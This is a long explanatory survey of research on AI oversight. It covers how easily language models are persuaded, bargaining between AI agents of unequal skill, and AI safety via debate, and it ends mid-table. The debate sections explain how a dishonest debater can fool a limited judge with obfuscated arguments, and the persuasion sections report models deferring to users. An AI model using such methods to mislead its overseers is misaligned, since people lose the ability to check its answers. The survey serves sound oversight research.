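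Most of the difference between the Qwen models came from one of the three sets of questions, which asked whether statements were hate speech. The smaller model scored 61.1% on that set and the larger 19.6%. On general knowledge, the larger model was slightly ahead, with 60.7% to 57.9%. But the smaller model's hate-speech score fell to 4.9% when Huang and colleagues asked it to state its confidence along with each answer. Asking for confidence lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, so it does not seem to make models more resistant.

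*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis (Roy, 2025), compared four Qwen 1.5 models as they played invented characters and reacted to arguments about propaganda claims. When the persuaders were also Qwen models, the listener with 7 billion parameters was the easiest to move. In response to their own arguments, the 7-billion model moved by 0.14 and the 14-billion model by about 0.01, on a scale where zero means no change in belief. But when Roy included persuaders from other families, the most resistant listener was the smallest Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters. These scores measure how far beliefs moved, not whether they became more accurate.

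The clearest evidence that larger models resist persuasion better comes from legal cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models on 15 appeals that had divided real judges. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite side. In one version of the test, the model saw only the facts and the argument, and in the other it also saw its earlier decision. The table shows how often models with reasoning switched on changed their verdict.

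| Larger / smaller model | Argument only | Own earlier decision also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 / Haiku 4.5 | 11% / 44% | 55% / 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7% / 82% | 10% / 63% |
| GPT-5.1 / GPT-5-nano | 17% / 70% | 11% / 53% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-8B | 93% / 72% | 69% / 78% |

The larger model was harder to persuade in seven of these eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. Reasoning made less difference. Models that reasoned more were harder to persuade in 19 of 30 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis also cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found both larger models and reasoning models were less easily persuaded. However, these legal cases have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error.

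*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compared larger and smaller models from the same families as they tried to influence one another. Larger models were more persuasive overall, but mainly in groups made up of copies of a single model. When groups mixed different models, the systematic advantage of size disappeared, so a wider size gap didn't reliably give the larger model more influence over the smaller one. Smaller models' arguments did backfire more often, though, leaving listeners firmer in their original view.

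### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers test resistance. Suttle and Lillis tested the same judges on the same cases with a single argument and with two opposing ones, and in the second test they measured how much the more persuasive advocate's identity affected the verdict. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning appeared to be the most resistant of all 20 judges because it could barely tell a strong argument from a weak one. On average, the more successful advocate in each pairing won only about 59% of the time, yet the model changed its verdict in 82% of cases after reading a single opposing argument. When it read two arguments, swapping their order reversed 58% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

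Training is another likely cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger Qwen models may have had more training that made them agreeable, but they did not test this by varying the training. Consistent with this idea, Claude Sonnet changed its verdict five times as often when the opposing argument came as a user's reply to its own decision, which looks like deference to the user. But the GPT-5.1 results went the other way, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

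Huang and colleagues showed that training can change a model's resistance without changing its size. Training on 400 examples of resisting persuasion raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.7% to 79.3%, but Llama 70B's only from 13.1% to 13.7%. A high score doesn't show that a model is a good judge, because all the arguments in the test were for wrong answers. A model that never changed its mind would score perfectly, but it would also ignore every valid correction.

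A third explanation for the 7-billion model's weakness, from Roy, is that it may have been able to follow an argument but not resist it, while smaller models did not understand the argument and the 14-billion model held firmer views. Nobody has tested this by measuring separately how well each model understands an argument and how well it can refute one. The legal results give the explanation little support, since the small models there were generally swayed most by a single argument. If it is right for some tasks, moderately improving a weak judge could make the judge easier to mislead, until further improvement made it harder.

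## Bargaining between parties of unequal skill

A bargainer who gives in too easily may still get a worthwhile deal, whereas a listener who gives in to a bad argument gets a wrong answer. Suppose a seller will accept 60 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation prices, and the gap between them leaves 40 to divide. At a price of 80, each gains 20. If the seller is much the better bargainer and gets 92, the seller gains 32 and the buyer 8. As long as both keep to their limits, a skill gap of any size can only move the price between 60 and 100.

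### Shares, joint value and power

Negotiation researchers call this kind of haggling distributive, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Most real negotiations are also partly integrative, meaning the right terms can increase the total. Suppose delivery of the bicycle is worth 15 to the buyer and would cost the seller 5. With delivery included, the seller needs at least 65 and the buyer will pay up to 115, so they now have 50 to divide. To gain the extra 10, someone has to discover that the buyer cares about delivery and that the seller can provide it cheaply. Holding out for a high price is a different skill, and a person may be good at one and poor at the other.

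Skill also differs from bargaining power. If another customer has already offered the seller 85, the seller will refuse anything lower, and the range shrinks from 40 to 15. The seller will probably get a better price without bargaining any better. Similarly, a buyer who needs the bicycle tonight will give way sooner than one who can wait a month.

Preparation can partly make up for a lack of power. In *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power*, high-power negotiators in a control group of 21 pairs outscored their opponents by an average of 8.2 points. In another 42 pairs, the low-power negotiators had a goal or a plan, and the high-power side no longer had a detectable advantage. Results varied widely in these small groups, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

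### How much ability matters among people

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and numerous personality traits all predicted how negotiations turned out. The effects were stronger in field data than in laboratory studies. Researchers had long agreed that individual differences hardly mattered in negotiation, a consensus the paper traces to an early review of limited data.

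In *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein (2021) described the evidence for the effect of these differences as relatively weak, even after the meta-analysis. She argues that theories have paid too little attention to the pair, because a negotiator's result always depends on the other person too.

Ability also helps much more with some parts of a negotiation than with others. *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (Barry and Friedman, 1998) shows this in two experiments. In the first, 184 pairs of graduate management students haggled over the unit price of an industrial commodity. Sellers were told to accept no less than $10, and buyers to pay no more than $35. The measure of ability was each student's score on the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools.

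The correlation between test scores and gains was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Test scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in buyers' gains. Gains varied considerably, with a standard deviation of $5.62 in a range of $25, so a lack of variation does not explain the weak correlations.

Ambition was a much better predictor of gains. The correlation between students' target prices and their gains was 0.57 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers, although students reported their targets only afterwards and may have adjusted them to fit the result. Markedly extraverted students did worse against markedly introverted ones, whether selling or buying. The average price was $18.01 when the extravert sold and $23.07 when the extravert bought, though there were only 34 such pairs. The extraverts seem to have lost money at the start by making counteroffers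 too close to the other side's opening offer.

The students in this experiment knew their limits and had little to work out, but in the second experiment, 49 pairs had to invent the terms themselves. One student in each pair represented the developer of a shopping mall and the other a large store, and they negotiated how freely the store could sublet its space or change its use. Two trained raters who did not know the study's purpose then scored the 43 resulting agreements.

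This time, more able pairs tended to reach better agreements. A pair's combined test scores correlated at 0.40 with the total value of the agreement and at 0.50 with how fully it served both sides' interests. One able negotiator was enough to improve the agreement, and a second improved it further.

But the more able negotiator did not keep the benefit. The developer's ability correlated at 0.50 with the deal's value to the store and at −0.26 with its value to the developer, though the second correlation could be due to chance. The ability of the store's negotiator made no detectable difference to either side. These figures come from one invented contract and only 38 pairs with complete test scores, and a different contract might have let the developers keep more. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a skill gap always hurts the weaker side. A more capable opponent can be an advantage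 when the problem is hard and both sides want it solved.

Intelligence predicts little about who gets the larger share, but the split does not seem to be mostly luck. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a study by Elfenbein and four colleagues of nearly 150 MBA students in groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, in a different simulation each time, including a merger and a car purchase. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that negotiators performed at a similar level from one negotiation to another. If results were luck, success against one opponent would not predict success against the next.

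People's negotiating behaviour is also fairly stable. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* reports a study in which the members of four-person groups took turns negotiating with one another. Negotiators behaved largely the same way whoever they faced, and their partners had only a moderate influence. Some people therefore seem to be better bargainers than others, but general intelligence tests are a poor way to identify them.

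### When AI models bargain with each other

Small AI models can be bad at haggling. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiators with four small OpenAI models on the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each negotiating with a copy of itself, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 difference. When selling, several of the models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

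The models also made little use of bargaining power. In one set of trials, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000, whether the seller had a strong or weak position. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models are no better at negotiating, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, suggests the opposite. It had nine models buy from and sell to one another. The main tests used a random sample of 50 from a set of 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and made the first offer, and the two could then bargain for up to 30 rounds.

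OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, against one another and against the strong model DeepSeek-R1. Larger versions bargained better, getting bigger discounts when buying and giving smaller ones when selling.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. To see what this would cost users, the researchers took 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed and compared each result with a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1.

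| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about +2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about +2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.3% | −7% |

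Part of this lopsidedness probably comes from the setup. Two strong agents settled only about 6% below the retail price, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid just 6% or 7% more than a strong buyer did. A weak seller could lose much more. The average price in these negotiations was about $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects the most expensive products.

A model that wins a larger share of each deal can still leave its user poorer if the other side keeps walking away. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit on each sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 best balanced profit per sale with the number of sales and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

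### Why the stronger model doesn't always get more

General ability predicted how the parties split the profit less reliably in a newer set of 9,840 negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The total profit depended on the quantity, so the two sides could increase the profit as well as divide it.

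Stronger models created more total profit. The strongest tier achieved 98.9% of the maximum and the weakest 91.0%. To see how the models split the profit, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got a larger share in either role, but how much larger depended on its opponent. Upgrading the buyer's model raised the buyer's share by 10.4 points when the seller was weak, but by only 2.7 when the seller was strong. The seller's model again had a larger effect on the split, about 11 points on average compared with about 7 for the buyer's. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini against the same buyer.

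This order did not hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is highly capable, but it kept only 27.3% of the profit when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and 66.7% as a buyer. Liang and Xu suspect that differences in training explain the gap, but they did not test this. A model with high general ability may still bargain poorly in one role.

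Impatience changed the split of profit more than ability or company did. Both agents' instructions stated how quickly their profits would shrink with delay. With each further round, a patient agent lost 10% of its remaining profit and the most impatient lost 60%. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the profit when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. That difference of roughly 40 points comes from bargaining power and is more than twice the 17-point gap between the highest and lowest shares in the table.

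Liang and Xu conclude that capability creates value and patience divides it. In their main analysis, a model's tier accounted for 66% of the explained variation in total profit but only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 7% and 90%, respectively. These figures overstate the contrast because every model negotiated against a copy of itself, so neither side had an advantage in ability to use. All the factors together also explained only 7% of all the variation in total profit and 15% of the variation in shares.

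### Project Deal and the unnoticed loss

Unlike these imaginary sales, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a market on the company's messaging platform. The agents did not consult the employees once trading began.

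The market ran in four versions at the same time. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead, so the same person could have a strong agent in one version and a weak one in another. People handed over the goods in only one version, and they did not know which until the end.

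In the two mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item when different agents traded it. Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial amounts in a market where the median price was $12 and the average was $20.05. One seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and for $38 when represented by Haiku.

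Anthropic points out a weakness in the price estimates. Participants got their models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding keen customers, some of the $2.68 came from better searching, not better haggling. The owner benefits either way, but only haggling takes the money from the other side.

The choice of model mattered more than the owner's instructions, and telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and they were no more likely to sell. Buyers who did this paid no less.

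Afterwards, the participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the deals without knowing which model had made them. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, which could be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku.

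Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real but moderate preference. An average fairness rating near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Finally, everybody in the real market had Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent, and people might look more closely at a deal if they had lost their own money on it.

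Such losses are still likely to go unnoticed. A seller who would have accepted $30 for a bicycle and gets $38 has done well by their own standard. They would notice the $27 they missed out on only by comparing this sale with another sale of the same bicycle, which in ordinary life never happens. Even Project Deal's participants, who could compare four markets, were mostly comparing different collections of items, and a person may reasonably prefer a book they wanted to a few extra dollars.

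### Knowing what the other side wants

A weaker bargainer might hope to catch up by learning more about the other side. In the bicycle sale, a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants delivery can offer it in return for a higher price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents make this kind of trade. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms to settle, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

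The researchers scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best deal possible). Without the lists, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had the buyer's list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's fall is small enough to be chance, but the scores showed no sign of the expected gain. When only the buyer had a list, neither score changed much.

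The agents had understood the information, and their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but they failed to use it to bargain. Sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted without asking for much in return, so they mostly used a list of the buyer's wishes to decide what to give away. Buyers were more inclined to hold out. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different models or warranties, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost no extra money for it.

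The first figure anyone proposed affected the final price much more than how strongly either side cared about price. People are prone to the same mistake, as the extraverted students were, but the first figure was one of several influences on them.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the missing step by having the agent name, before each offer, something it would give up and something it wanted in exchange. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Both sides used the same model throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a much stronger agent would exploit what it knew about a weaker one. It does show that giving one side information it lacked does not necessarily help that side.

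### When a bargainer is in the position of a judge

A reservation price protects a weaker bargainer only if the bargainer can tell when an offer crosses it. In the bicycle sale, that means comparing two numbers, but some models sometimes fail to do this. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded its budget as a buyer at an overall rate of about 12% and sold below cost at a rate of about 8%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%.

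The supply contracts were harder to check, because a buyer had to estimate how much of an order it would sell to know whether the deal was profitable. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never did when each model faced a copy of itself. When the strongest models from different companies faced one another, three of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. In most of these mistakes, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Liang and Xu found that the failures clustered in the two models without step-by-step reasoning, which were also the oldest, so either reasoning or general progress could explain the difference.

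Much like a judge, these buyers had to decide whether a claim was true, in this case that the contract was worth its price. They had all the information they needed but could not reliably do the calculation, and researchers can count their errors. The bicycle sale is different because no price between 60 and 100 is the correct way to divide the 40. A buyer who pays 92 has not come to believe anything false, so an extra $2.68 per item does not measure how often an overseer would approve a wrong answer.

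Bargaining also lacks a neutral judge. Each side argues for its own interest, decides whether to accept, and can leave. An overseer has no stake in which adviser wins, which should help, but also has no reservation price. The losses in these markets are therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk in oversight.

The survey in Project Deal is closer to the overseer's problem, because its participants assessed work an AI had done for them. They knew what they had wanted and could see every deal, yet they gave the stronger and weaker agents nearly the same ratings. A company that relied on such ratings to choose or train its agents would have had little reason to prefer Opus. The participants lacked feedback on what a better result would have been, like the students who trusted a bad adviser until someone told them the right answers. Anthropic could measure the difference only because it ran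 the market four times and 161 items sold more than once.

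## Why a second advocate can help a weaker judge

The people in Project Deal whose agents got poor prices had nobody to tell them so. Someone who stood to gain from exposing a bad deal might have told them. Courts rely on the same idea when they let each side attack the other's case. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica note that the belief in competition as a source of information has motivated free speech, a free press and the adversarial legal system. Economic theory supports this belief only under certain conditions, and additional conditions must hold when the judge lacks ability rather than information.

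### Rival sellers and a naive buyer

In a persuasion game, interested parties try to influence a decision-maker by revealing facts. They may hold facts back, but the decision-maker can verify anything they reveal. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) used such games to study when competition between the parties leads to good decisions.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a scanner, and the manufacturer has certified test results that it can withhold but not forge. A shrewd buyer reasons that a company with good results would show them, so a company that withholds its results must have bad ones. A company with middling results then does better to show them than to let the buyer assume the worst, and in the end only the company with the worst results has no reason to disclose them. Milgrom and Roberts find that a buyer like this, who knows which facts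 are relevant and what the seller wants, may not need competition. A naive buyer, who draws no conclusion from silence, may buy a scanner with faults the company didn't disclose.

A rival manufacturer can protect the naive buyer if the manufacturers' interests are opposed enough, though competition alone does not generally do so. Whichever scanner is better, its maker wants the hospital to see every result for both machines. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it may be.

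A second maker doesn't help the hospital if the makers can forge certificates, because the hospital then has two impressive files and no way to choose between them. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debate, which can't usefully address whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. A second maker also doesn't help if both scanners share a fault, since neither maker gains by mentioning it. For this reason, debate is designed as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without that rule, the debaters have an incentive to collaborate at the expense of accuracy. Finally, a rival can't reveal A's bad results if it has never seen them.

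The naive buyer lacks facts and suspicion but understands a fact once someone shows it to them. These games therefore model an information gap, not a capability gap.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold in some settings but not others. This is plausible because a false story has to fit every true fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit.

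"AI safety via debate" uses a game to illustrate how a second advocate can help a weaker judge. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue that it shows a dog, says that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Each of Bob's answers commits him to more claims about the picture, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult when they played the game informally, but they did not run a formal experiment.

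A second advocate can help only if the judge accepts that refuting one claim can be enough to win. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving an opponent's points unanswered, but the honest side in an AI debate may ignore nine of ten points and attack only the tenth. A judge who found one of the other nine moving may still be tempted to side with the dishonest side.

### What a limited judge can settle in theory

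Irving and colleagues then asked how hard a question could be before debate stopped working. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If that power is two, doubling the question's length roughly quadruples the number of steps. The program represents a judge who can do only a limited amount of work but never makes a mistake. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

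A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. An adviser who supplies a solution for the judge to check extends this to NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. For example, a large sudoku can be hard to solve but is easy to check. Two debaters who take turns extend it to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who would win a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. Optimal play means that both debaters always make the best possible move, so the theorem doesn't cover debates in which one is more skilled.

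Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a second advocate lets the judge settle questions that a written proof from a single adviser could not, however skilled the adviser. A judge who asks one adviser randomly chosen questions can also settle everything in PSPACE, but this method requires full knowledge of how the final check works. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that anyone could use it with human judgement, because that would amount to reading the code of the judge's mind. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adding cross-examination to debate extends its reach from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

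Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem is still useful because its proof shows how a judge can reach the right answer while doing only a tiny part of the work.

### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose each step of a calculation multiplies the previous result by 7 and keeps the last four digits. Alice and Bob agree on the starting number but disagree about the result after 1,024 steps. Alice is wrong because she changed the result of step 389 and continued from there. The judge can reliably do one multiplication but doesn't have time to do all 1,024.

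The judge asks Alice for the number after step 512. Bob has a different number, so their calculations must first differ somewhere in the first 512 steps. They agree on the number after step 256, which leaves steps 257 to 512. They also agree after step 384 but not after step 448. Each answer halves the disputed part, and after ten answers only step 389 is left. Both say the number before it was 4306, but Alice says the next is 0152 and Bob says 0142. The judge multiplies 4306 by 7, gets 30,142, and decides for Bob.

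Bob can lose only by disputing a correct step. If Alice had been right from the start, the same procedure would have ended with Bob defending a false multiplication. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one question, so a million steps take 20 halvings and still end in one multiplication. How skilled the judge is relative to the debaters therefore doesn't matter here, as long as the judge can follow the halving and do the last step.

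The procedure also protects the judge from accumulating errors. A judge who gets 1% of multiplications wrong, at random, would complete all 1,024 without an error only about once in 30,000 attempts. With two competent debaters, the same judge decides correctly 99% of the time. But the decision now depends on one multiplication, and if the judge gets it wrong, Alice wins regardless of the other 1,023 steps.

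Pointing out a flaw to a judge isn't always enough. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest judge model chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had already identified the flaw. These debates were selected because the judge failed, so they don't show how often judges err.

A judge doesn't always need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues give an example from an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. The researchers are uneasy about relying on this, though, because people may not be good at checking statements they don't understand, and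 much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to rules.

Halving also requires each step to have one correct result. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation of 1,024 coin tosses came up heads every time. Heads is a plausible result for any one toss, so a judge who checks a single toss finds nothing wrong, even though the whole sequence is almost impossible. Predictions about economies or epidemics involve chance in the same way.

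### How little the judge has to read

In the halving procedure, the judge follows ten exchanges before checking anything. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of this reading is necessary. They define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge can read, from the question and the debate together, and still decide every case correctly.

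Their method replaces the halving with one accusation. Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob names a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. The calculation takes the form of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. With 1,024 gates, Bob needs 10 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads 3 more: the gate's two inputs and the output that Alice gave it. The judge therefore reads 13 bits of a debate that contains more than a thousand.

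The main theorem is that the functions a debate can decide while the judge reads O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Here n is the length of the question in bits, O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n, and PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the question's length. So if debate can settle a question efficiently, it can do so with the judge reading very little. The judge can't read much less than this when every bit of the question can affect the answer. In that case the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or at least log₂ n − 3 if it chooses at random what to read and may be wrong a third of the time.

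Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits would take about 20 queries, but that is the minimum when every bit matters, and some questions may take more. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the formula above gives an upper limit of 43 bits. Both numbers are small, but they are counts of bits, not human judgements. Checking whether one gate follows from its inputs is trivial, whereas deciding whether one sentence of a legal argument follows from the last may take an expert hours. The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power.

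### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob wins the dispute over 1,024 steps because he can do the calculation himself and knows where Alice went wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the honest debater knows that an argument is false but can't find the flaw. Such an argument may be easy to make even when neither debater can find its flaw.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She argues that nothing between 2 and the number's square root divides it, then splits this range in two and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. But if finding one would take either of them centuries, Bob has to guess which half it is in, and guess again at each of about a thousand halvings. He will almost certainly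 end up at a number that isn't a divisor. The judge does one division, correctly finds a remainder, and decides for Alice.

The judge made no mistake, and a more careful judge would have done the same. Bob was also no less able than Alice, who may not know the divisor either. Her ignorance even helps her, because Bob can't get her to reveal what she doesn't know. Here he could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions may have no such shortcut.

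The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, because that would rule out every sound argument. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could make the same case. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters who admit they can't settle a question and successfully argue that nobody could in the time available. This would at least replace some wrong answers with no answer. But they point out that debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins.

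### Three ways to help the honest debater

The first reply limits the problems that debate should tackle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation. As Elasky and colleagues summarise the result, exponentially greater resources give a dishonest opponent no advantage. Human judgement is an "oracle" that both the debaters and the judge can consult. The debaters predict what people would say, while the judge asks an actual person, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

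The drawback is that the honest debater must be able to work through the whole argument. If an argument has q parts, each with q parts of its own, and so on for d levels, there are q^d statements at the bottom. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for such an argument, but that the computation would still grow in proportion to q^d. With 99 parts and three levels, there are 970,299 statements. For the 600-digit number, the honest debater would have to search for the divisor directly, which neither side can do.

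*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025) changes the honest debater's task. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones. The estimator says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to identify which is false. The prover then picks one and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw and doesn't know where it is, she can't tell which estimate to attack.

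This works only if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion, so the protocol assumes that the argument is "stable" in this sense. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 smaller claims all being true, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance. If the smaller claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. The dispute then depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100%, which nobody can judge. The protocol's guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's.

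Li and colleagues removed both of these weaknesses but kept the assumption of stability. In one of their examples, Alice claims that a majority of the papers on a subject support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she counts 66 in favour. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 are in favour, so she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which reports are false, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of hitting a false one. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single false report could overturn her majority, and he might have to check them all. The protocol lets Bob object to such a fragile argument, and Alice then loses immediately.

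Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how fragile an argument is. Bob picks a part of Alice's argument at random, and he chooses how likely he is to pick each part. If her errors are enough to overturn her conclusion, the best chance he can guarantee of picking a false part, whichever errors she has made, is 1/ρ. When two-thirds of a large number of papers are in favour, ρ is 4. When a conclusion needs all 99 of its parts to be true, ρ is 99.

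Bob picks a part, Alice divides it again, and after d levels the judge checks a single statement. Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every part correctly and divide the question so that ρ never exceeds the limit. Both results hold for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy no matter how the other plays.

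A single debate may therefore have little chance of catching a lie, so the judge has to repeat it. The table shows how much repetition this takes with 99 parts at each level and a ρ of 4. Unlike the theorem, the last column includes a judge who wrongly rejects a true statement in 1% of checks, at random. It assumes that Alice loses overall if she loses any one debate.

| Levels | Statements at the bottom | Least chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance of catching it | Chance that an honest Alice loses |
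|---|---|---|---|---|
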